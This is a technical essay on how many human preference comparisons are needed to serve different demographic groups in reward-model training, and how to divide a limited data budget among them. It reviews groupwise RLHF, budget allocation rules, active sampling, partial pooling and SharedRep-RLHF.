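A pilot of 400 comparisons could not distinguish these curves, because they differ by only about a third of a percentage point in the middle. Measuring an error rate that precisely would take more than 70,000 independent test comparisons. Yet an error of 0.22 is out of reach on one curve and achievable within an ordinary budget on the other.

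Rolf and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. They drew a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres and fitted the curves to estimate what share of a new dataset should come from one genre to minimize the higher of the two genres' errors. Across ten different pilots, the recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, the same size as the pilot. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%, or from less than one review to about 33,000. They advise caution, especially when the new dataset is much larger than the pilot, and suggest treating the result as one signal among several.

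Real data can also depart from the formula. The fits apply only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 records depending on the dataset, so the formula may not hold for a very small group. Extra data can also hurt, which the shared term does not allow for. In the skin-lesion data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study of only benign lesions. Removing that study raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

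A pilot is still worth running. A modest extrapolation, say from 400 comparisons to 800, is much safer than one to 40,000, and the developer can refit the curve after each round of collection. If doubling the group's data barely changes the error, the developer can find that out before paying for another doubling.

### Groups that overlap

Neither approach handles people who belong to several groups at once. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each model, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose groupwise learning from human feedback, an algorithm that avoids this problem. It uses a single comparison per user to learn one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account.

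They measure success by distortion. Suppose each person values each possible answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and call this value utility. The best fixed mix for a group is the set of probabilities over answers (such as 60% faith-based and 40% secular) that gives its members the highest average utility when everyone in the group gets the same mix. Then

distortion = (average utility of the group's best fixed mix) / (average utility the policy gives the group)

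A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well as that mix, and 1.25 means it does 80% as well. Like regret, distortion uses a benchmark specific to the group, but it is a ratio rather than a difference. Distortion can fall below 1 because a policy that recognises several groups can give different members different answers.

The algorithm keeps a mix of answers and a weight for every group. For each user it does the following:

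1. Combine the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, in proportion to their weights.
2. Show the user two answers and record which one they choose.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the mix towards the winner and away from the loser, without letting it stray too far from the reference policy.
4. Raise the weight of any group whose own mix did better on this comparison than the combined one.

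The final policy is an average of the policies from every step. One comparison from a 70-year-old woman who speaks Tamil updates the mixes for older people, women and Tamil speakers, so the groups don't have to divide the data between them.

The pairs can be sampled passively or actively. Passive sampling picks two answers at random. Active sampling draws one answer from the current policy for that user and picks the other at random from the remaining answers, so fewer comparisons involve answers the policy would rarely give.

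Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee for all the groups simultaneously. It limits how far any fixed mix could beat the policy within a group, measured as the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. If N_g is the expected number of sampled users who belong to group g, this error is at most

8 × √(R × H / N_g) + 8 × R × H / N_g

R is the number of answers minus one for active sampling, and the number of possible pairs for passive sampling. H combines the allowed distance from the reference policy, the confidence level and the logarithm of the number of groups.

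With four possible answers, 20 equal groups, active sampling, 95% confidence and no limit on the distance from the reference policy, R is 3 and H is about 13.2. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 means that no fixed mix beats the policy by more than 55% to 45%, and it requires R × H / N_g to be about 0.00015. For a single prompt, that takes roughly 260,000 users per group, or 5.2 million in total if the groups don't overlap. Passive sampling would need about twice as many.

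Such bounds are useful for their rates, which show how the requirement changes with other quantities. The square-root rule roughly holds here too, but for users sampled from the group instead of comparisons. Increasing the number of groups from 20 to 200, while keeping each at 5% of the population, raises the requirement from 260,000 to only about 350,000 users per group, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. Active sampling divides the requirement by half the number of answers, or by 50 if there are 100 answers to choose from.

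### What happened with far less data

The experiments used far fewer people than the bound would require. One used data from a tasting in which people rated four coffees. After the researchers set aside some respondents for choosing the groups, 3,369 remained. The researchers turned each training respondent's ratings into one simulated comparison and used other respondents' ratings to measure distortion. The six overlapping groups ranged from 483 people aged 45 or over to the whole sample. Averaged over many runs, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 with groupwise learning and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method for finding one policy that no alternative would beat across the whole population. The worst-served group therefore got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed mix with groupwise learning and 78% with Nash learning.

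Each training run included only about 435 people aged 45 or over. With that number, the bound gives a maximum error of about 2.5. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for that group, even though the algorithm served every group fairly well.

However, serving the four coffees at random, with no training, gave a distortion of 1.12, which is better than 1.28. Methods that pooled everyone's preferences did worse than random serving for some groups because they moved towards the majority's favourites. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 with groupwise learning, 1.36 with the Nash method and 1.74 with random answers, which were sometimes false.

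Active sampling helped only a little in practice. It lowered the worst-group distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 for the coffees and from 1.099 to 1.070 for the written answers, where it needed about half as many comparisons to match the final result of passive sampling. With only four or six answers to choose from, there were few comparisons to save.

Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose several of the groups for having tastes that differed from the majority's, which favours a method that takes groups into account, and that they had explored the coffee data before settling on the groups. They also didn't test their algorithm against other methods that use group membership. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the replies a language model could write. The experiments suggest that a few hundred people per group can be enough when the set of options is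 small and fixed, but they don't show how many an assistant would need.

The theory also shows that some distortion can remain however many people take part. Suppose 17% of a group value the faith-based reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 83% value the faith-based reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards equal to four times these values, the group splits 50–50 on every pair of replies, even though the faith-based reply gives an average utility of 0.17 and each of the others gives only 0.083. One comparison per person shows which reply someone prefers, but not how much they value it. Under the same model, no method using such comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about 2.07 for every group.

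This problem shrinks when a group's members want similar things. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion approaches 1, given enough comparisons, if nearly all members share a favourite answer and the policy can choose it. When members disagree sharply, asking them to rate how strongly they feel may help more than collecting more comparisons.

### Does global representation take 10 million samples?

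Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) give a much larger number in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. According to their abstract, current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while "true global representation" requires 10 million to 100 million. They argue that no system trained on human feedback can represent diverse values, be practical to train and withstand manipulation at the same time, which they call the alignment trilemma.

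They never derive the figure of 10 million, and it doesn't follow from their definition. They call a policy representative if its estimated value is within ε of its average value to the whole population. The number of people needed to estimate an average depends on how much people vary and how precise the estimate must be, but hardly at all on the size of the population. If each person rates a policy between 0 and 1, about 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average within 0.01, the strictest tolerance in the abstract, at 95% confidence. Estimating the averages for a million policies at once, with the same tolerance and confidence, would take fewer than 90,000 people. Comparisons carry less information than ratings, and a truly random sample of the world's population would be very hard to recruit, but neither fact justifies the 10 million figure.

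The paper's formal bounds don't give the number either. One of them is proportional to the population divided by ε², where ε is the tolerance. For 8 billion people and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 80 trillion samples, before multiplying by the number of ways someone might try to manipulate the system. The bound in the abstract counts computing operations instead of samples. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments rely on worst-case reasoning, may overstate what is needed in particular settings, and have not been validated empirically.

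The paper's figure for current practice is also doubtful. In some places it gives about 1,000 annotators, and in others 1,000 to 10,000 preference pairs. Anthropic's HH data alone has far more than 10,000 comparisons, from far fewer than 1,000 annotators. The paper's underlying complaint, that too few kinds of people supply the data, is easier to defend than its numbers.

A requirement of 10 million comparisons could still be right if the goal were instead to represent each group separately. In the learning-curve example, a group needs 2,500 comparisons for a tolerated error of 0.26. If 4,000 groups around the world each needed that many, and each comparison counted towards only one group, the total would be 10 million. With a tolerated error of 0.30, the total would be 2.5 million, and it could be far less if the groups overlapped.

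## How should a limited budget be divided among groups?

A developer may not be able to afford as many comparisons as every group needs. Comparisons from a small or remote group usually cost more than those from a large one, so the same money tends to buy the fewest comparisons where coverage is poorest. The best division depends on these prices and on which groups the developer most wants to reduce errors for.

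### What does a comparison cost?

The comparison itself can be cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of open reward models, estimates that each human comparison cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those prices, 1,000 comparisons from country C would cost at most $700.

People hired at similar pay can be very different. *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural awareness, paid native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese $18 an hour, or $0.30 for a one-minute judgment. Most of them were international college students, and the rest were Japanese workers who had lived abroad. People who have never left their country may be harder to reach, and their views may differ. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, paid institutional consultant rates that varied by country.

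Payment schemes also affect how many people take part. Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual set of exam questions, could earn $0.50 per question for 300 to 500 questions and $0.70 for 1,201 to 2,000. At these base rates, 2,000 questions cost $1,400 from one person and $1,000 from five people who submit 400 each. This may be reasonable for exam questions, whose answers don't depend on who submits them, but for preference data it would mean paying more to collect the views of fewer people.

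Developers who buy from a data company face further costs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries for six weeks. Buyers usually discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. Lambert also writes that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the developer's current family of models. A group's data therefore loses some of its value as models change, and the developer has to keep paying to maintain coverage.

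The next table shows how these costs could add up for three groups. All the figures are assumptions. Each person judges 20 pairs, and ten people judge each translated pair.

| Cost per comparison | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Recruitment | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Translation | none | $0.30 | $3.50 |
| Quality checks | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
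| Total | $0.80 | $1.60 | $6.40 |
| Total per usable comparison, if the developer discards one in five | $1.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |

Pay is 63% of the total cost for the largest group and 8% for the smallest. Halving the smallest group's pay would save less than 4% of that group's cost and probably make recruitment harder. Having more people judge each translated pair would save more, but the comparisons would cover fewer prompts.

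### Finding members of a small group

If a group makes up 1% of the population, a developer who recruits from the general public needs an average of 100 recruits to find one member and about 7,800 to find 78. To have a 95% chance of finding 78, the developer needs about 9,300.

The cost of finding group members depends on what the other recruits do. If everyone first answers a screening question for $0.20, finding each member costs about $20. If everyone judges 20 pairs at $0.50 each before the developer learns who belongs to the group, each member costs about $1,000, although the other comparisons may be useful for other groups. Targeted recruitment, for instance through a community organisation or a local-language newspaper, is cheaper than screening if it costs less than $20 per member. However, the resulting sample may be less representative, since an organisation mostly reaches its own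 supporters.

When recruitment is expensive, it makes sense to ask each person for more comparisons. Suppose recruiting someone costs F and each comparison they make costs c. With the variances W (within one person's choices) and B (between people) from the earlier example, the cheapest number of comparisons per person for a given precision is

√((F / c) × (W / B))

The best number of comparisons per person, n, minimises the total cost, m × (F + nc), while holding the standard error fixed. Here m is the number of people, F is the cost of recruiting each person, and c is the cost of each comparison. If each comparison costs $0.50, the best n is about 5 when recruitment costs $2 per person and about 20 when it costs $40.

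For the smallest group in the table, recruitment costs $40 per person, and translation and checks raise the cost of each further comparison to $4.40. The best number of comparisons per person is then about 7. At that number, the example about shorter answers would take 108 people and cost about $7,600, compared with 78 people and about $10,000 at 20 comparisons each. Each comparison costs more at 7 per person ($10.11 before discards) than at 20 ($6.40), so a developer who buys the cheapest comparisons can end up paying more for the same precision.

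### Burdens that aren't financial

A small community needs almost as large a sample as a big one. For the question about shorter answers, 62 people were enough for a very large population. In a community of 300 adults, the required sample under sampling theory is still about 52, or more than one adult in six. If three developers each wanted a fresh sample for two models a year, they would need 312 participants a year, more than the community's 300 adults.

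Higher pay doesn't remove this burden, and the same few volunteers may end up answering for their whole group. They may also get used to judging chatbots and no longer be typical of that group. Developers could ask less of participants by sharing data, if participants agree, or by asking only about topics where a pilot study found a real difference from other groups.

Besides giving their time, annotators risk being identified. *GENDIS* had three annotators from each country, who each spent about 10 to 12 hours on the task. It reported background information only for whole country teams and left out sensitive characteristics, because readers might otherwise have recognised individuals. In a small community, neighbours may know who took part even without a published description.

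A developer can account for such burdens in a budget by limiting how many people or comparisons it requests from a group. Treating them as an extra cost per comparison protects the group less, because a developer with a large enough budget could always justify another request.

### Three ways to spend $110,000

Suppose the three groups in the price table make up 80%, 15% and 5% of an assistant's users. A usable comparison costs $1, $2 and $8 respectively, and the developer has $110,000 to spend. To keep the example simple, each group's error variance is 1/n after n comparisons, and comparisons from one group don't reduce another's error.

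One approach is to minimize the largest error of any group. Moving money from a better-covered group to the one with the largest error reduces that maximum, until every group has the same error and therefore the same number of comparisons. One comparison from each group costs $11 in total, so the budget buys 10,000 from each. The smallest group's comparisons cost $80,000, or 73% of the budget.

Another approach is to minimise the average variance across users, which weights each group by its share w:

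minimise the sum over groups of w / n, with the sum of c × n equal to the budget

An extra comparison reduces a group's term by about w / n², and a dollar buys 1/c comparisons. A dollar therefore reduces the average by w / (c × n²). At the best allocation this amount is the same for every group, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving a dollar. It follows that

n is proportional to √(w / c)

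When every group has the same number of comparisons, a dollar spent on the largest group reduces the average 128 times as much as a dollar spent on the smallest. The average rule therefore moves money to the largest group until a dollar reduces the average equally in both groups.

A third approach sets a floor for each group and uses the average rule for the rest of the budget. Suppose the developer tolerates a standard error of at most 0.0125, which takes 6,400 comparisons per group. The average rule alone would give the smallest group only about 4,200, so the developer first spends $51,200 on 6,400 comparisons from that group. It then divides the remaining $58,800 between the other two groups in proportion to √(w / c), which puts both above the floor.

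| | Equal error | Lowest average variance | Floor of 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from the largest group | 10,000 | 47,400 | 36,500 |
| Comparisons from the middle group | 10,000 | 14,500 | 11,200 |
| Comparisons from the smallest group | 10,000 | 4,200 | 6,400 |
| Share of money spent on the smallest group | 73% | 30% | 47% |
| Standard error in the smallest group | 0.0100 | 0.0154 | 0.0125 |
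| Average variance, with equal error as 100 | 100 | 39 | 43 |

Compared with equal error, the average rule lowers the average variance by a factor of 2.6 but makes the smallest group's standard error 1.5 times as high. The floor removes more than half of that increase and raises the average variance only 10% above its minimum. Higher floors raise the average variance quickly. It is 32% above the minimum with a floor of 8,000, 59% with a floor of 9,000, and 156% with a floor of 10,000, which is the same as equal error.

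The floor looks like the best choice in this example, but that depends on the prices and on how much error the smallest group can tolerate. Lower prices would help under every rule. Under the equal-error allocation, a group that is expensive to reach also reduces the other groups' precision. Cutting the smallest group's price from $8 to $4 would raise that allocation from 10,000 to about 15,700 comparisons for every group.

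The best split also depends on the formula for error. If error fell with the square root of the number of comparisons, as in the earlier learning-curve example, minimising the average error would make n proportional to (w / c)^(2/3), and the smallest group would get only about 2,500 comparisons.

### How do these rules relate to Neyman's?

Survey statisticians have a similar rule, named after Jerzy Neyman. It minimises the variance of a single estimate for the whole population, such as the percentage of all users who prefer the shorter answer. If a group has share w and its members' answers have standard deviation σ, its sample should be proportional to w × σ. When prices differ, the rule becomes

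n is proportional to w × σ / √c

The share now appears without a square root. An error in one group affects the population's estimate in proportion to the group's share, w, and variance squares that effect, so the minimised variance contains w² rather than w. With equal standard deviations, the developer would buy about 76,300, 10,100 and 1,700 comparisons. The smallest group's standard error would be 0.024, nearly two and a half times what it would be if every group had the same standard error.

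This allocation makes sense for a single policy based on the overall average, but not for serving each group separately. Two developers who both aim to "minimise variance" can differ by a factor of 2.5 in how many comparisons they buy from the smallest group, depending on whether they mean the variance of the overall average or of each group's estimate.

Differences in σ also change the other rules. Equal error requires n to be proportional to σ², so a group with twice the σ needs four times as many comparisons. Minimising the average variance makes n proportional to σ × √(w / c).

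A budget may also have to cover different kinds of judgment. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide money between verified answers and cheaper human comparisons of two AI-generated answers to minimise the variance of the final estimate. Their framework needs some verified answers because comparisons alone can't remove the AI systems' errors. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. For advice on medicines in country C, the verified answers might come from pharmacists.

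### Learning where the money should go

These rules assume that the developer knows how much each group's answers vary. Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, include a method that learns this while collecting data. It spends a fixed part of the budget evenly across groups. After that, it repeatedly samples the group with the highest value of

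(estimated w × σ + an allowance for uncertainty) / n

The even start and the allowance both protect groups with little data. Suppose 70% of people in country C prefer the faith-based reply. The first five people sampled have about a 17% chance of all making the same choice, which would make the estimated standard deviation zero. Without protection, the algorithm could then stop collecting data from C. But the method is designed to estimate the population's average, so a group with a 1% share will still get little beyond its even start.

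Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, direct collection towards the worst-served group instead:

1. Measure the current model's loss for each group on a checking set reserved for that purpose.
2. Collect a new record from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on that record.
4. Repeat, then average the models from all the steps.

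They prove that for convex losses, the worst group's loss approaches the lowest attainable level at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. Group robust preference optimization has the same rate, but here each step uses a new record, so the guarantee covers the group's population and not just the existing dataset. The bound also includes twice the possible error in the measured group losses, which depends mainly on the size of the smallest checking set. A developer with 30 checking comparisons from group C can't reliably tell when to collect from C next, however many training comparisons it can buy.

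Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that one difficult group could absorb all the effort, as group D would in the earlier example. They suggest mixing each group's data with data from the whole population. With a mixture of 70% from D and 30% from the population, the developer no longer spends everything on D. But if country C makes up 1% of the population, it receives only 0.3% of the new records, even though more data would help C and not D. Mixing therefore mainly benefits large groups. C would do better if the developer allocated collection according to how much the last batch reduced each group's error.

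A group's loss can also look low by chance when it has little data. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by favouring groups whose loss could plausibly be the highest. If C's estimated loss is 0.50, give or take 0.30, and another group's is 0.60, give or take 0.05, the developer samples C first because its loss could be as high as 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the other group. If C turns out to be well served, its range narrows and the other group becomes the priority.

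### Can one model serve many groups with less data?

The three-group example assumed that each group learns only from its own comparisons. Multi-distribution learning studies the opposite case, in which one shared model has to work for k groups. The aim is to keep the model's worst-group error within ε of the lowest that any shared model could achieve.

Let d measure the complexity of the available models. Formally, it is their Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension: the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the amounts of data are

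fixed equal samples: d × k / ε²

adaptive sampling: (d + k) / ε²

In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove the second result, which matches the best known lower limit. Peng (2023) independently reached nearly the same number in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. With d = 1,000, 20 groups and ε = 0.05, the first formula gives 8 million samples, about 20 times the 408,000 from the second. Neither number is a usable target, because the omitted factors could be large.

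Both algorithms need fewer samples because data from any group can help rule out poor models. The d/ε² term for learning the model therefore appears only once, rather than once per group. Each extra group adds about 1/ε² samples, roughly the number needed to check the model on that group. The algorithms use the same kind of two-player game as group robust preference optimization, but they collect new data as the game proceeds.

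The saving is probably smaller in preference learning. The benchmark is the best shared model, which can be poor when groups want opposite things, as in the three-country example. Including the user's group as an input can fix this, but if each group then needs its own parameters, d grows with k and most of the saving disappears.

The result also applies to a randomised model, which picks one of several models each time it makes a prediction. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues show that insisting on a single fixed model from the original class can raise the amount of data needed back to the order of d × k / ε². A developer that wants one ordinary reward model may therefore not get the full benefit.

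Adaptively collected data may also be less useful for auditing later models. Peng notes that a dataset needs on the order of d × k / ε² records to measure the error of every possible model in every group. Adaptive sampling needs fewer because it collects records that help find one good solution.

### How many rounds of collection?

A developer that buys data through contracts can't use adaptive algorithms that choose a group again after every record. Lambert writes that buyers may have to book annotators weeks ahead for high-demand work, and that data arrives in weekly batches. A six-week contract therefore gives the developer at most six chances to change the allocation, and probably fewer because of recruitment delays.

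In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) calculate how many more samples are needed when there are few rounds of sampling. Their proof uses groups whose difficulty varies and isn't known in advance. In a simplified version with 100 groups, 89 might need 10 comparisons each, ten might need 100 each, and one might need 1,000. A sample of 10 comparisons is enough to recognise an easy group but not to distinguish the hardest group from the ten in the middle.

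| Rounds | What the developer collects | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 from every group | 100,000 |
| Two | 100 from every group, then 1,000 from the hardest | 11,000 |
| Three | 10 from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 remaining, then 1,000 from the hardest | 3,100 |

The second round saves far more than the third. More generally, when a perfect shared model exists, the amount of data needed in r rounds is roughly

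d × k^(a/r) / ε

where a is between 1 and 2. With 100 groups and a = 2, the factor k^(a/r) is about 4.6 for six rounds. A single round, where the developer has to fix all the samples in advance, needs about k times the data for one group, or a factor of 100.

People's preferences vary too much for one shared model to fit everyone perfectly. For this harder case, Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only (d + k) / ε² samples if it runs for about √k rounds, or roughly ten rounds for 100 groups. They also show that making the number of rounds grow much more slowly with k would probably require a new kind of algorithm. A developer with only three rounds could still adapt by spending part of the money evenly, moving the next part towards groups whose error is still falling, and reserving the last for groups below their floor.

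### Choosing whose comparisons to buy

Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition is a recent method that combines several of these ideas. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses AI-generated labels for most comparisons and can afford human labels for a few. The developer has to choose both whom to ask and what to ask them. (How accurate such AI labels are for different groups is a separate question.)

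Each person has a supervision utility, which measures how accurately the training labels represent their choices. It equals 1 minus the average squared error of the labels, and a comparison with a human label counts as having no error. The method chooses a fixed number of human labels to maximise

the sum over people of w × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

where U is a person's supervision utility and w is their weight. At ρ = 1, this amounts to maximising the weighted average utility. Lower values of ρ give more priority to people whose labels are inaccurate. At ρ = −5, the same small improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.75 as for someone with 0.85. The developer can also raise w for members of a chosen target group.

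Before buying a label, the developer must estimate how much error it would remove. The method compares the base model's prediction with the average prediction of three other language models. If the base model gives the first answer a 90% chance of winning and the others average 30%, the estimated squared error is 0.57. If all four predict 90%, it is 0.09. The method then repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in the objective. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best set for those estimates. But if all four models are wrong about country C in the same way, C will appear to need little human input.

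Their theorem about minimums connects the method to coverage targets. Suppose every person belongs to exactly one group, each group has a minimum average utility, and some choice of comparisons within the budget meets all the minimums. Then there are positive weights, one per group, for which at least one best solution at ρ = 1 meets every minimum. That solution also has the highest average utility among all solutions that meet the minimums.

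In the proof, each group first gets the fewest comparisons that reach its minimum, starting with those that remove the most error. The rest of the budget goes to the comparisons that remove the most error overall. Each group's weight is then set so that the last comparisons chosen in different groups become about equally valuable. The floor in the $110,000 example works similarly. The average rule would choose 6,400 comparisons from the smallest group if that group counted for about 3.9 times its share.

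The developer can't get these weights from the theorem in advance, since they depend on the true errors. The theorem also applies only to a fixed number of equally priced labels, and doesn't cover minimums that the budget can't meet. The experiments used a simpler scheme with one adjustable weight for one target group. Ding and colleagues say this scheme may not satisfy every feasible set of minimums.

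In the main experiments, human labels covered 20% of the comparisons. The target group was a random 10% of the people in each collection. The next table gives utilities, multiplied by 100, for the collection of African personas.

| Choice of human labels | Average | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare-aware, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
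| Welfare-aware, double weight for the target group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Across four regional collections, moving from equal weights to the last setting raised the target group's utility by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered average utility by 0.1 to 0.2. Utility also fell slightly for the worst-served tenth in most collections, despite the lower ρ. Doubling the target group's weight while keeping ρ at 1 raised its utility by 9 to 10 points and gave the group over a third of the human labels. Reducing ρ weakened this priority because the target group's members soon became better served than others.

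These scores describe the training labels, and buying a label improves them automatically. Whether the trained model improves is a more important test. Ding and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train a model with four billion parameters. Average utility was higher when they used only the dataset's own labels than when they used only AI-generated labels. With 20% of the dataset's own labels, the welfare-aware method achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement, compared with 50% to 59% for the strongest alternative.

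The choice of priorities mattered much less after training. The researchers tried four settings of the weights and ρ in two collections. For people whose comparisons were in the training set, each utility measure varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. In the same collections, the welfare-aware method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. Choosing informative comparisons therefore affected the trained model more clearly than choosing whose comparisons to prioritize.

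One possible reason is that the model applied what it learned about one person to others. The target group was also random, so its members had no reason to share distinctive preferences. Extra data might help a real community with such preferences more, but the experiment didn't test this. For now, a 4-point gain in the quality of a group's labels is weak evidence that its members will get noticeably better answers.

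The "human" labels in these training experiments were also synthetic. A language model supplied the preferences of invented personas, and the researchers treated those preferences as correct. A separate test with regional opinion surveys examined only the choice of labels, without training a model. Thirteen human raters later ranked some of the trained models' answers and, on average, placed the welfare-aware model about as high as the model trained on all the dataset's labels. They judged whether an answer suited a written persona description, so their rankings don't show whether real members of any group would be satisfied.

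## Can other groups' data or simulated answers fill the gap?

A developer who can't afford enough comparisons from country C has two cheaper substitutes. They can use existing comparisons from other groups, which may contain information about C's preferences, or have a language model simulate answers from C's residents. Either can lower a reward model's error for C. How much they help depends on how much C's preferences differ from the other groups' and how well the language model imitates C's residents. Measuring that difference or the quality of the imitation requires some data from C.

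### Partial pooling

Suppose ten people in C have each judged 20 pairs and chose the shorter answer 70% of the time on average, against 50% in other countries. The developer could rely on the ten people alone, whose average has a standard error of 7.1 points, or ignore them and assume 50%. Partial pooling is a statistical method for mixing the two:

estimate for C = v × (C's own average) + (1 − v) × (average of the other groups)

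v = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + squared standard error of C's average)

If countries' true rates vary around the common average with a standard deviation of 10 points, v is 0.66 and the estimate for C is 63%, with a typical error of 5.8 points. Reaching that error with C's data alone would take 15 people, so the other countries' data improves the estimate as much as five more people from C would.

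Collecting more data from the other countries hardly changes this number once the developer knows their average well. The number depends instead on how much the groups differ. The table applies the formula to the earlier target of 78 people, which gives a margin of error of 5 points.

| Standard deviation between groups (points) | People from C that the other groups' data replaces | People from C still needed |
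|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 77 |
| 10 | 5 | 73 |
| 5 | 20 | 58 |
| 3 | 56 | 22 |

Borrowing data from other groups saves a lot only when the groups are very similar. The saving is also an average over groups, and the estimate for an unusual group can get worse. If group C's true rate is 80%, the mixed estimate from ten people will be about 70% on average, and its typical error rises to 11 points. Partial pooling pulls every group's estimate towards the middle, which is risky for a developer who wants to protect the groups that a common model serves worst.

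### A shared layer with a few weights per group

SharedRep-RLHF applies a similar idea to reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues designed it as a remedy for MaxMin-RLHF, which learns each group's rewards from that group's comparisons alone. Their reward model scores an answer for group g as

reward = φ · (B × w_g)

Here φ is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the prompt and answer. B is a table whose columns are preference features that all groups share, and w_g holds group g's weights on those features. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. If the features were brevity and cheerfulness, C's weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. Comparisons from all groups train B, but only C's comparisons train C's weights. A separate reward model for C would have to learn one number for each entry in φ from C's data alone, which is 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2.

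The next table gives the tuned model's average score by the minority's standards, in the same film-review and school-mathematics tasks as before.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
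| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than MaxMin-RLHF did with a 20% minority. At 1%, it closed over two-fifths of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF's score and the score with known rewards. On mathematics, it scored higher than MaxMin-RLHF at minority shares of 10% and below, but lower at 15% and 20%. With partial pooling, the advantage should shrink as a group's own data grows. But SharedRep-RLHF's own score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority supplied more data, which partial pooling wouldn't explain, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation in training.

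The film-review task also suited the method. The simulated majority wanted only short reviews, and the minority partly wanted them too, so the majority's data was informative about something the minority cared about. In a smaller test on chatbot dialogue, Mukherjee and colleagues gave the groups less compatible tastes. The minority wanted only helpful answers, while the majority cared mostly about harmlessness. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, close to the 0.032 achieved with known rewards, while the majority's score fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

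### Can a group's error shrink without its own data?

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the gains with an error bound. For separate reward models, the bound depends on each group's own number of comparisons, but for SharedRep-RLHF they claim a bound for every group that shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons across groups. They keep this claim in the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026. If the claim were correct, C would need no target, because enough comparisons from country A would make C's rewards accurate.

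The claim can't hold for a group with no comparisons. If group C has none, its weights don't appear in the training loss, so every setting of them fits the data equally well. The weights could have C caring only about brevity or only about cheerfulness. These two settings can't both be close to what people in C want, yet the bound would apply to both.

The problem arises in the proof in the paper's extended version, which adds up errors over all the comparisons, with a different error for each group, and then treats the errors as equal across groups. Without that step, the argument could at most limit the average squared error over all comparisons. A group with 1% of the data could have a squared error 100 times that average, even if the average stays within the limit.

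A theorem that SharedRep-RLHF outperforms MaxMin-RLHF has a separate flaw. It assumes that every reward model under consideration gives clearly different scores to different answers on at least one prompt. This is false because one of those models scores every answer zero.

The theory also doesn't explain the experimental gains. Each experiment had two groups, with two shared features for film reviews and 16 for mathematics. When there are at least as many features as groups, each group can have its own feature, so the best fit is the same as with separate reward models. The gains more plausibly come from the training process, as the majority's comparisons shape the shared layer and the minority's weights build on it. This could be useful in practice, but it provides no guarantee from which to derive a smaller target.

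### When does a group's own data matter most?

Sometimes other people's data works as well as a group's own. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of a fixed amount of training data from 0% to 100%. They used coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. Their X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

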